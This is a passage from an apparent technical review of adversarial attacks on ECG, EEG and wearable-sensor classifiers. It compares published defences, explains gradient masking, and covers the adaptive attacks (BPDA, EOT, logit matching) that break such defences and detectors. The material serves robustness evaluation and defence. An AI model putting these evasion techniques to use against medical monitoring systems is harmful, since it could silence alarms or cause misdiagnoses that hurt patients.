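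The federated study shows the same masking effect. PGD lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 2.8 points but its average recall (sensitivity) by 8.7 points, from 88.8% to 80.1%. This average must give all five classes equal weight, because an average weighted by class size would equal the accuracy. Çelik and Güllü do not report recall for each class, so readers cannot tell which kinds of arrhythmia the network missed.

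*Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification* (2020) handles class imbalance by up-sampling the rare classes until all are about the same size, in both the training and test sets. This brings overall accuracy close to balanced accuracy, but it also makes the test set look larger than it is. With the class sizes of Hossain and colleagues, each fusion beat would appear about 112 times, and changing the prediction for one original fusion beat would shift accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. Reporting the sensitivity and number of original beats for each class avoids both problems.

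### Wearables and brain-computer interfaces

Chowdhury and Hossain define both FGSM and PGD in their 2026 study but report only FGSM results. They converted EEG recordings into spectrograms, images of how the signal's frequencies change over time, and compared their own small network with three others. Their network's accuracy was 88.2% on clean data and fell to 73.0% in a first FGSM test. In further tests at ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, its accuracy was between 99.9% and 100%.

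An attack should not make a classifier more accurate. With four equally common classes, as in the motor imagery data, a perfect attack at ε = 0.5 on images with values from 0 to 1 would reduce accuracy to at most 25%. Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the results look unusually strong and attribute them to the spectrograms, consistent training and averaging over ten networks.

Another explanation is that the networks in the later tests had trained on FGSM examples, as the name "robust model" on one of the plots suggests. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. The accuracy of DeepConvNet, one of the comparison networks, rose from 47.7% on clean data to 99.4% at ε = 0.1, which fits this explanation. Testing the same networks with PGD, or with FGSM computed from the predicted label, would help to check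 it.

*Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) tests an attack on a model that recognises 12 activities from three wearable devices, worn on the chest, wrist and ankle. The chest device includes an ECG sensor, but the attacker can read and change only the ankle data. A separate network, trained in advance with ε = 0.3, turns the ankle readings into a perturbation meant to make the model report a chosen activity.

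In tests by Kurniawan and colleagues, more than half of the attacks succeeded for every pair of true and chosen activities when the attacker had trained the network on real data from all three devices. Success fell when the attacker had to estimate the chest and wrist readings from other people's data. But they did not run FGSM, PGD or C&W. They rank C&W above BIM and BIM above FGSM by success rate from earlier literature, without matching the budgets.

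An evaluator could add PGD to this experiment, using the same ε and a mask that limits its changes to the nine ankle measurements. PGD would still have an advantage, because its gradients depend on the chest and wrist readings, which the ankle attacker cannot see. The difference between the two success rates would therefore give a rough idea of how much protection the unseen sensors provide.

Inconsistent tests are a problem outside medicine too. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 studies of attacks and defences for industrial sensor systems. It finds that researchers evaluate defences on different datasets and against different attack models, which makes it hard to tell which defence best suits a real system.

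## What the attacks show about defences

Most defences for medical sensor data change how developers train the classifier. Others clean the signal before classification, or combine several predictions for each input. An evaluator can easily overrate any of these defences, because a network can withstand an attack computed on another network and still fail when the evaluator attacks it directly.

### Training on attacked inputs

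Adversarial training approximates a min-max problem, with an attack such as PGD as the inner step. Two later losses, both devised for image classifiers, separate accuracy from stability more explicitly. The first, TRADES (2019), is

L(x, y) + β · max over permitted δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ. The second term contains no label, so it penalises any change in the prediction within the budget, even on an ECG the network already misclassifies. A larger β usually gives more robustness and lower accuracy on clean data.

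MART (2020) concentrates on inputs that the network finds difficult:

B(x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

B is the cross-entropy on the attacked input plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives a trace a weight of 0.05 when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 95%, and 0.7 when it assigns 30%. Experts disagree on some of the difficult ECG traces, so MART may give the most weight to the least reliable labels.

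The ECG studies below all use plain adversarial training, so it is unclear whether either loss would do better on their data.

### Penalising sensitivity

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss and needs no attacked inputs. Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value. For a single input, the version that Ma and Liang used on 12-lead ECGs is, up to a constant,

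L(x, y) + λ · √( sum over all k and d of (∂Z_k/∂x_d)² )

In the bedside alarm example, the derivatives are the four weights, so the square root is 1.428. Halving all the weights and the constant would halve the penalty without changing any of the alarm's decisions, so the attacker would still need to change the inputs by the same amount. The cross-entropy only partly prevents training from shrinking the logits in this way.

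Noise-to-signal (NSR) regularisation avoids this problem by dividing the sensitivity by the logit itself:

R = ε · ‖w_y‖₁ / |Z_y|

Here w_y is the gradient of the correct class's logit, and its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With ε = 1, the alarm has R = 2.6/0.52 = 5. The inverse, 0.20, is the budget at which FGSM silences the alarm. In a linear model like this one, halving R doubles the budget that FGSM and PGD need.

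Both penalties measure the slope only at the clean input. If the network's output curves within the budget, the penalty can be small while PGD still finds an error, so these defences need testing with an iterative attack.

### Distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks in turn. The first learns from the cardiologists' labels. The second learns from the first one's probabilities, known as soft labels, which might describe a trace as 70% atrial fibrillation and 30% other rhythm. Both use a softmax with a temperature T:

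p_i = e^(Z_i/T) / (sum over all k of e^(Z_k/T))

With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at a temperature (T) of 1, and 55% and 45% at T = 20. Developers train the network at a high temperature and then use it at T = 1. The logits are then so large that the probabilities are very close to 0 or 1 and the gradient of the loss is almost zero. This hinders attacks that follow that gradient, but an attack can still use the logits directly, as C&W did when it broke the defence on images.

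Shao and colleagues set T to 1 unless they state otherwise, and this seems to apply to their main distillation results. If so, those results test only the effect of soft labels. Their own method, adversarial distillation training, adds SAP examples to the training of both networks.

### Attacking the defended network itself

Shao and colleagues tested these defences on CinC 2017 with the same 13-layer architecture throughout. They trained five networks for each method and ran every PGD and SAP test twice. First they computed the attack on an undefended network and gave the altered traces to the defended one. Then they computed it on the defended network itself. The table gives average accuracy in percent at ε = 10, with 20 steps for PGD.

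| Defence | PGD computed on undefended network | PGD computed on defended network | SAP computed on defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 75.2 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
| Distillation | 75.6 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| NSR regularisation | 83.2 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.4 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |

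Every defence looks useful against the transfer attack in the first column. When the evaluator attacks the defended network directly, Jacobian regularisation does no better than no defence, and distillation does only slightly better. The ranking is the same in both PGD columns, but the gap between the best and worst defence grows from 11 percentage points to 43.

The transfer test also lacks a control. An undefended network would also correctly classify some traces that fool another undefended network trained from a different random start. Shao and colleagues had five undefended networks and could have measured this by attacking one and testing another. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 75.2% is due to Jacobian regularisation.

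The Jacobian networks may serve as the missing control, because their penalty probably had almost no effect. Shao and colleagues took λ = 44 from Ma and Liang, who had chosen it for traces scaled to between −1 and 1. In the example window, one unit on that scale equals 1,500 of CinC 2017's stored units. If Shao's networks read stored units, as their budget suggests, the derivatives are about 1,500 times smaller, so the same λ penalises them very little. This would explain why these networks were no more robust than undefended ones, and would mean that an ordinary network gets about 75% in the transfer test.

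The drops in accuracy that Shao and colleagues report imply that every method was 86% to 87% accurate on clean recordings. These figures may be too high. Shao and colleagues describe copying the atrial fibrillation recordings once and the noise recordings several times to balance the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets, so roughly a quarter of the test inputs would have an exact copy in the training set. The two methods that train on attacked inputs would have learned from attacked versions of these copies, which may have given them an advantage over the penalties.

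Adversarial distillation training beat plain adversarial training by 2.6 points under direct PGD, while repeated runs of either method varied by only about 0.4 points. But it trains two networks for 100 epochs each instead of one, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Most of the robustness comes from the second network. Accuracy was 79.8% when only that network trained on attacked inputs, and 74.6% when only the first did.

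Shao and colleagues did not run C&W. Their nearest equivalent is the Boundary Attack, which also searches for a small change. They computed 250 to 300 adversarial traces on each undefended network, and the defended networks classified 88% to 92% of them correctly. The differences between defences were within the variation between runs, and Jacobian regularisation, at 89.8%, looked as good as the other defences.

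They chose not to run the Boundary Attack directly on the defended networks because every trace it produced would fool those networks by construction. As with C&W, the size of the changes would have been the informative result.

### Twelve-lead ECGs and the choice of budget

Ma and Liang ran their 100-step PGD directly on each defended network. In the example window from their CPSC2018 data, ε = 0.01 is 15 microvolts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

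| Training | Clean | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, up to ε = 0.01 | 83 | 79 | 64 | 22 | 1 |
| Adversarial, up to ε = 0.05 | 73 | 65 | 57 | 47 | 19 |
| Adversarial, up to ε = 0.1 | 63 | 58 | 51 | 44 | 32 |
| NSR regularisation | 83 | 80 | 67 | 30 | 4 |
| Jacobian regularisation, λ = 44 | 80 | 77 | 68 | 45 | 6 |

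Jacobian regularisation worked here, with the penalty tuned to the scale of the data. This suggests that its failure on CinC 2017 was due more to the borrowed penalty setting than to the method.

Ma and Liang conclude that NSR regularisation outperforms adversarial training at ε = 0.01, but the scores of 64%, 67% and 68% are too close to rank. With only 450 test recordings, each score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The differences are clearer with larger perturbations. At ε = 0.03, Jacobian regularisation kept more than twice the accuracy of the network trained at ε = 0.01.

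Adversarial training protected the network mainly against perturbations no larger than those used in training. Training with larger perturbations extended the protection but lowered accuracy on clean data, from 83% at ε = 0.01 to 63% at ε = 0.1. Ma and Liang suggest that large perturbations push training examples across the best decision boundary. Training at ε = 0.1 also requires the network to be insensitive to ST changes that two of the nine diagnoses depend on.

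### Ensembles that learn different features

An ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by several networks. An attacker has to fool enough of them to change the average, but networks trained on the same data often share weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang tried to make three networks differ. Their paper, *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, appeared in the journal *Patterns* in December 2024, following a 2022 preprint.

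One method, decorrelation, trains the networks one after another and penalises each new one if linear regression can easily predict its internal features from those of an earlier network. The other, Fourier partitioning, gives the first network the whole signal and each of the other two a different set of frequencies.

In the paper's preprint, PGD targeted only one of the three networks, but in the published version it switched to the next network at each step and so attacked all three. The table gives accuracy in percent on CinC 2017.

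| Ensemble | Clean | ε = 10, one attacked | ε = 10, all attacked | ε = 50, one attacked | ε = 50, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 72.5 | 66.8 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6 | 73.9 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 5.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 60.1 | 58.6 |

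The preprint's test used PGD against only one of the three networks, so the other two faced a transfer attack. Partitioning made the networks different enough to resist that transfer, but they remained vulnerable to an attack on all three. At ε = 75, the combination of decorrelation and partitioning scored 44.6% in the preprint, against 32.6% for adversarial training. In the published test, the combination scored 1.1% and adversarial training scored 25.8%.

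On CPSC2018, the published attack with ε = 0.025 reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 33.0% for the ordinary ensemble and to 24.4% for the decorrelated and partitioned one. With adversarial training, accuracy was 40.4% under attack but only 58.4% on clean recordings. For this last ensemble, the paper gives identical figures for PGD and SAP at every budget and on every measure, so one set may be a copying error.

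Wiedeman and Wang now emphasise a different benefit of the ensemble. When its three networks disagree, the prediction may be wrong, and the software can refer the trace to a clinician. One of their measures is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all thresholds for certainty. With all networks attacked at ε = 50 on CinC 2017, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble scored 67.7% and the ordinary one 17.5%.

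This could be useful in a clinic that has time to review the flagged traces. However, the attack was designed only to cause misclassification. An attacker who knew about the referral rule could also try to make all three networks give the same wrong diagnosis, and the published results do not cover that case.

### Cleaning the input

Purification removes the perturbation before the signal reaches the classifier. Recent versions use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data step by step. The defender adds random noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and too much could also erase a P wave.

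In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call existing diffusion defences "impractically slow" and attribute their limited robustness to low noise levels. Their method adds more noise in both stages and uses a correction to keep the result close to the original input.

Attacking through a purifier takes a lot of computation because the purifier is random and has many steps. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a suitable test on recorded speech, which is a one-dimensional signal like an ECG. The attack runs the purifier normally but replaces its gradient with an approximation that is easier to compute. It also averages the gradient over eight random runs at each of 20 PGD steps, so attacking one recording takes 160 runs of the whole defence.

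Even under this attack, the paper's method had a combined error (the error rate on clean speech plus the error rate under attack) of 14.2% on one detector, compared with 18.3% for standard diffusion purification. The test used 120 genuine and 120 fake recordings, so the gap equals about five recordings of one kind. The evaluation left out another purifier, WavePurifier, because each run needs three diffusion passes, which shows that a slow defence can go untested against attacks that might break it.

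### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

FGSM, PGD and C&W can only find adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing can show that none exists within a certain distance of an input. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy and return the most common class.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower bound p₁ for the probability of that class and an upper bound p₂ for the runner-up.
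4. Calculate the certified radius r.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the formula for the radius:

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm of at most r. Because p₁ and p₂ come from random samples, the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

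In the alarm example, noise with σ = 0.5 changes the logit by a standard deviation of 0.5 × 1.428 = 0.714. The alarm then sounds in 76.7% of noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of r = 0.364. This is exactly the size of the smallest change that silences the alarm, which an ideal C&W attack would find. Estimating the percentage from 1,000 copies with 99.9% confidence reduces the certified radius to about 0.30. On a deep network, C&W gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error and the certificate gives a lower limit. To compare the two, the evaluator has to run C&W on the smoothed classifier.

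For a long ECG, an ℓ2 certificate covers very small changes per sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the radius at 99.9% confidence is about 2.46σ. With noise of 50 microvolts, the certified ℓ2 radius is at most 123 microvolts, or 1.3 microvolts per sample when spread evenly over 9,000 samples. Covering the whole ℓ∞ budget of 10 microvolts needs a radius of 949 microvolts and noise of about 385 microvolts, which is larger than a typical P wave. A network trained on noisy traces can average out some of this noise, but fine detail would be hard to recover. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to gas sensors, describes the same trade-off, in which more noise increases robustness but lowers standard accuracy.

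The certificate also applies only to the data to which the defender adds noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) found that processing after this point can change the size of the perturbation by orders of magnitude. For example, if ECG software adds noise to a network's internal features, the radius limits changes in those features, so it cannot be read in microvolts. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses dynamic time warping instead of ℓ2 distance to certify anomaly detectors, and this may suit signals whose timing varies.

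Accuracy under attack should never fall below the certified accuracy for the same set of allowed changes. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) checked this on network-traffic data and found that accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to conservative bounds, which were computed from only 200 noisy copies of each input.

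Other causes are just as plausible. The attack was transferred from a decision-tree model, and a direct attack might have done more damage. The paper also points out that the two percentages have different denominators, because its robustness figure excludes inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures.

### CPR against adversarial training and smoothing

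In December 2025, Jia and Liao compared several defences on PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead ECGs. Their own method, *CPR*, splits an ECG into two internal representations, one meant to contain the waves of the heartbeat and the other the background. A mask that marks where the waves are guides the first representation, which the classifier relies on. Training also keeps this representation stable when a single-step attack alters the trace, so *CPR* includes a form of adversarial training that takes relatively little compute.

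The table gives F1 scores, which combine a model's sensitivity with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Jia and Liao do not state the SAP budget for this comparison.

| Defence | Clean | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| *CPR* | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

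Adversarial training was clearly the most robust defence and barely reduced performance on clean data. Jia and Liao call it an "oracle" because the model was trained on the same attack they tested with. The comparison would be fairer with a second attack that was not used to train any of the defences.

The paper also says that *CPR* matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing. The two have the same F1 score under SAP, but *CPR* provides no certified radius, so their scores could still differ under a stronger attack. The paper's mathematical argument covers only perturbations outside the mask, where the heartbeat's waves are absent, but SAP can also alter the waves.

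The tests of *CPR*'s components also raise doubts about the explanation. A simpler version with "naive" separation of the two representations scored 0.608 under SAP, against 0.613 for the full method in the same test. This difference of 0.005 is much smaller than the 0.022 variation between runs of *CPR* in the main comparison.

CardioDefense made the network less robust than it was with no defence. Jia and Liao explain that denoising preserves smooth perturbations, but that alone would leave the score near 0.532, its value without the defence. The denoiser may have removed useful detail from the attacked traces or introduced weaknesses of its own.

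### Protection against other attacks

Training on one attack can protect against another if both stay within a similar perturbation budget. Shao and colleagues trained on SAP examples, and accuracy was only about two points lower under direct PGD than under SAP. This is encouraging because PGD can make jagged changes that SAP cannot.

The choice of attack used in adversarial training still affects how well the defence works. *ADS Guard*, a 2026 paper proposing a defence for room-occupancy sensors, compared training on FGSM examples with training on PGD examples and found that PGD training gave consistently better results. Neither PGD training nor the new defence was best across all the networks and datasets.

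Protection against perturbations larger than the training budget varies. In Ma and Liang's tests, tripling the budget from 0.01 to 0.03 cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 64% to 22%. Wiedeman and Wang's ensemble, trained at ε = 10 on CinC 2017, fell from 78.6% to 53.3% when they raised the budget fivefold. Rhythm classes may be easier to protect than the ST changes in CPSC2018.

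Attacks that use a different norm are harder for adversarial training to cover. Training within an ℓ∞ budget of 10 microvolts never includes a single spike taller than that, even if the spike's ℓ2 length is no greater than that of a permitted change. Çelik and Güllü's C&W result doesn't show how much the norm matters, because they don't report the size of the changes.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily help with ordinary noise either. When Ma and Liang added random noise to the test recordings, accuracy fell significantly for all their adversarially trained networks as the noise grew. With NSR regularisation, accuracy hardly changed up to a noise level of 0.2, or 300 microvolts in the example window. Jacobian regularisation kept accuracy above 70% even at 0.6.

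### What robustness costs

The effect of a defence on clean accuracy depends heavily on the training method. On CPSC2018, adversarial training raised Ma and Liang's clean accuracy from 80% to 83% at ε = 0.01 and lowered it to 73% at ε = 0.05. Wiedeman and Wang trained at ε = 0.025 and got 58%.

Their training procedures probably account for much of this difference. Ma and Liang gave clean and attacked recordings equal weight and raised the budget gradually. Wiedeman and Wang replaced every batch with attacked recordings during two extra hours of training for each network. Fine-tuning on attacked data does not always reduce clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which concerns equipment that deflects stray particles in an accelerator, fine-tuning an ordinary network on PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 4.7% to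 18.6%, depending on the budget, and clean accuracy by 0.4%.

The next table compares computing costs. The last column counts how often the software has to run a network to classify one ECG.

| Defence | Training time | Runs per ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Ma and Liang | under 103 seconds an epoch | 1 |
| Adversarial training, Ma and Liang | about 600 seconds an epoch | 1 |
| NSR regularisation, Ma and Liang | about 600 seconds an epoch | 1 |
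| Jacobian regularisation, Ma and Liang | about 1,200 seconds an epoch | 1 |
| Ordinary ensemble, Wiedeman and Wang | 352 minutes a network | 3 |
| Decorrelated ensemble, Wiedeman and Wang | about 362 minutes a network | 3 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, Wiedeman and Wang | about 472 minutes a network | 3 |
| Randomised smoothing | depends on the network | one per noisy copy |

In Ma and Liang's tests, regularisation was no faster than adversarial training, although it does not require generating adversarial examples. Decorrelation added only about 3% to the training time but gave little protection by itself.

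For a wearable monitor, the last column matters more than training time, because the manufacturer trains the network only once. Adversarial training and regularisation add no delay, because the finished network is the same size and still runs once per prediction. Jia and Liao consider randomised smoothing too slow for real-time monitoring, but they give no timings, and none of the ECG studies here measured a defence's delay on a wearable.

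Whether the delay from smoothing is acceptable depends on the task. If a watch needs 20 milliseconds to run its network once, smoothing with 1,000 copies would take 20 seconds per decision. That would be too slow for an alarm that has to respond to every heartbeat, and continuous use would drain the battery, but a user who records a 30-second trace to check for atrial fibrillation might accept the wait. The watch could also send the trace to a phone or server for smoothing, though this would add a link that an attacker might intercept.

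## When a defence defeats the attack but is not robust

Some defences stop FGSM and PGD without removing any adversarial examples. They make the model's gradients useless to the attacker, an effect called gradient masking. PGD then steps in unhelpful directions or does not move at all, so the evaluator counts the input as robust, even though a different kind of search would find a small change that fools the model.

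Simply rescaling a model's output can mask its gradient. If the maker of the bedside alarm multiplies its logit by 1,000, the alarm's decisions stay the same because the logit keeps its sign. For the deteriorating patient, however, the logit rises from 0.52 to 520, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p, the probability of "alarm", to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is the logit's gradient multiplied by (p − 1), so it is exactly zero. FGSM therefore leaves all four vital signs unchanged at any ε, even though moving each of them by just over 0.20 still silences the alarm.

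### Flat, broken and random gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask its gradients and how to get around each one.

The gradient shrinks towards zero or grows too large to use when a defence chains many computations together, as a purifier does when it cleans a signal in many small steps. The attacker can avoid this by searching over a new variable that always produces an already clean signal. The purifier would leave that signal unchanged, so the attack can skip the purifier.

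Broken gradients come from steps that have no useful derivative. ECG software contains several such steps, such as rounding to whole microvolts. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around them by running the real software forwards but replacing these steps with a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can return its input unchanged, since a rounded trace is almost the same as the original.

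Defences that add noise or pick a transformation at random produce random gradients. A gradient from one random draw may be useless on the next, so Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine image defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up to their original claims. One of the seven broken defences, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used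 in training, so the network had learned from poor adversarial examples.

### How C&W broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation has roughly the same effect on a real network as the factor of 1,000 has on the alarm. Carlini and Wagner trained a distilled network at a temperature of 100 and found that the absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The cross-entropy gradient was so small that the software rounded it to zero.

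Dividing the distilled network's logits by 100 before the softmax made one older attack work again. It did not help FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Their own attacks use the logits directly. Compared with attacks on an undistilled network, these needed input changes about as large in ℓ∞ and slightly larger in ℓ0 and ℓ2, so distillation had added almost no robustness.

Shao and colleagues nevertheless argue for distillation on ECGs, partly because a higher temperature shrinks the network's gradients, which makes it harder for SAP to construct a perturbation. But smaller gradients can hinder the search without moving the nearest adversarial example further from the input, and this is what happened on images.

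### What later evaluators asked for

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), several of whom had been breaking defences, wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a guide for people who build them. They ask above all for an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence by someone who knows how it works. They see little value in testing against an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. By that standard, the white-box tests of Elnawawy and colleagues leave their anomaly detector largely untested, because the attacker never tries to evade it.

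The guide also includes a checklist. Some of its items are easy to apply to an ECG study:

- Double the number of attack steps and check that the success rate does not rise. An attacker who can afford 100 steps can usually afford 1,000.
- Repeat the attack from at least ten random starting points.
- Try an attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted class.
- Count an input as robust only if every attack failed on it.
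- Attack the model with the defence removed, to confirm that the attack works at all.

Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defences fail a few.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Almost all of these defences had already faced some kind of adaptive attack in their original papers, and the new attacks were usually simpler than the original ones. The paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

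One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask its gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient describes the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the input. The adversarially trained version had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the input at each of 100 steps, which smoothed out the jumps.

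One detector adds noise to an input and flags it if the logits shift too much. It catches PGD examples because PGD pushes an input deep into the wrong class and makes the model unusually confident. It also catches C&W examples, which stop right at the boundary, where noise easily flips the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked input's logits match those of an ordinary input from another class. By also averaging over the noise, they reduced the detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to zero. A detector for false glucose readings could have the same weakness if its designers tested it only on standard PGD and C&W examples.

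### Warning signs in published results

An evaluator can often spot masking in a table of results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats a white-box attack, a larger budget does not increase the success rate, an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs, and random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed.

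Each of these signs shows that the attack missed adversarial changes that exist, but gradient masking is not the only possible cause. In He and colleagues' tabular tests, BIM succeeded less often at large perturbation budgets because of its step settings. In *ECG-ATK-GAN*, FGSM beat PGD on one heartbeat classifier, probably because the attacks were generated using a different network.

The absence of all five signs doesn't prove robustness either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that the five signs do not cover every case of masking.

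### CASLCNet on 12-lead ECGs

CASLCNet, the network that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, shows several of these signs. It adds two components to an ordinary convolutional network. The first, channel-wise activation suppression, uses a small auxiliary classifier to guess the diagnosis and then reweights the network's 512 internal channels according to their importance for that diagnosis. The second replaces the usual final layers with neurons that compute an ℓ∞ distance:

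u = ‖f − w‖∞ + b

Here f is the list of 512 features, w is a list of learned values and b is a constant. If no feature changes by more than some amount, u cannot change by more than that amount. This guarantee covers only changes in the features, and the convolutional layers before them can turn a small change in the ECG into a large change in f.

Chen and colleagues trained CASLCNet with MART, using ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01 for CPSC2018. The test set has 450 recordings, 50 for each class.

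| Attack on CPSC2018 | ε | Accuracy (%) | Correct recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.89 | 382 |
| White noise | 0.01 | 84.89 | 382 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 86.67 | 390 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.01 | 84.89 | 382 |
| MI-FGSM, 100 steps | 0.01 | 61.33 | 276 |
| C&W, 100 steps | not given | 60.89 | 274 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.1 | 74.67 | 336 |
| SAP | 0.1 | 86.44 | 389 |

The clearest problem is that, at the same stated budget, MI-FGSM made the network misclassify at least 106 recordings that PGD left correctly classified. The two attacks differ mainly in momentum and starting point, so a gap of 24 percentage points is far too large for a network with useful gradients. At ε = 0.01, PGD did no more damage than white noise.

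If the MI-FGSM result is right, robust accuracy is at most 61.33% at ε = 0.01 and at every larger budget. The PGD figures of 84.00% at 0.03, 82.00% at 0.05 and 74.67% at 0.1 are then all too high, by 13 to 23 points.

Accuracy also rose under FGSM, and it rose under SAP as the budget grew, but these gains are weaker evidence because they amount to only eight and seven recordings. Chen and colleagues don't report a budget limit for C&W. Without one, the attack should have fooled the network on nearly every recording, so an accuracy of 60.89% would mean that its search failed.

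These figures suggest gradient masking, though the paper does not report it. Two parts of the design could plausibly cause it. The auxiliary classifier picks one diagnosis, and the gradient does not reflect that picking another would replace all 512 channel weights at once. In each distance neuron, only the feature furthest from its learned value affects u, so the other 511 features receive no gradient from that neuron. Carlini and Wagner had a similar problem when they tried to minimise an ℓ∞ norm by gradient descent, which kept switching between the two largest entries and made hardly any progress. MI-FGSM may have done so much better because its momentum term adds up gradients from successive steps.

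The channel weighting is more suspect than the distance neurons. The plain network scored 31.9% on a combined measure of clean and robust accuracy under PGD. Adding the distance neurons alone raised the score to 50.3%, adding the channel weighting alone raised it to 76.1%, and adding both raised it to 83.0%.

There are other explanations to consider:

- *Label leakage.* The network may have learned to read the correct label from the perturbation, as may have happened in Chowdhury and Hossain's EEG tests. This could explain the rise under FGSM, but not the gap between PGD and MI-FGSM.
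- *A larger budget for MI-FGSM.* Some versions of the attack have no clipping. One hundred steps of 0.001 could then have moved a value by 0.1, ten times the stated budget. Even so, PGD at ε = 0.1 left accuracy 13 points higher. The same fault on MIT-BIH would have let MI-FGSM move values across the entire scale, and accuracy there was still 88.43%, so the code probably does clip.
- *A weak PGD attack.* Chen and colleagues don't give the step size for their PGD tests, and it may have been too small. But their PGD attack did severe damage to the plain network on the same dataset, so the settings alone are unlikely to explain its failure on CASLCNet.

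Masking therefore seems the most likely explanation for the CPSC2018 results, though a fault in the code could also explain them. This matters for the paper's main claim because CASLCNet has its largest lead on this dataset. Its combined score under PGD is 83.0%, against 48.9% for Jacobian regularisation and 47.0% for NSR regularisation. Under MI-FGSM at ε = 0.01, however, its accuracy is 61%, which is lower than the 67% to 68% that Ma and Liang measured for the same two methods under PGD in 2020. This comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the recordings differently.

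### The 91.03% score on single heartbeats

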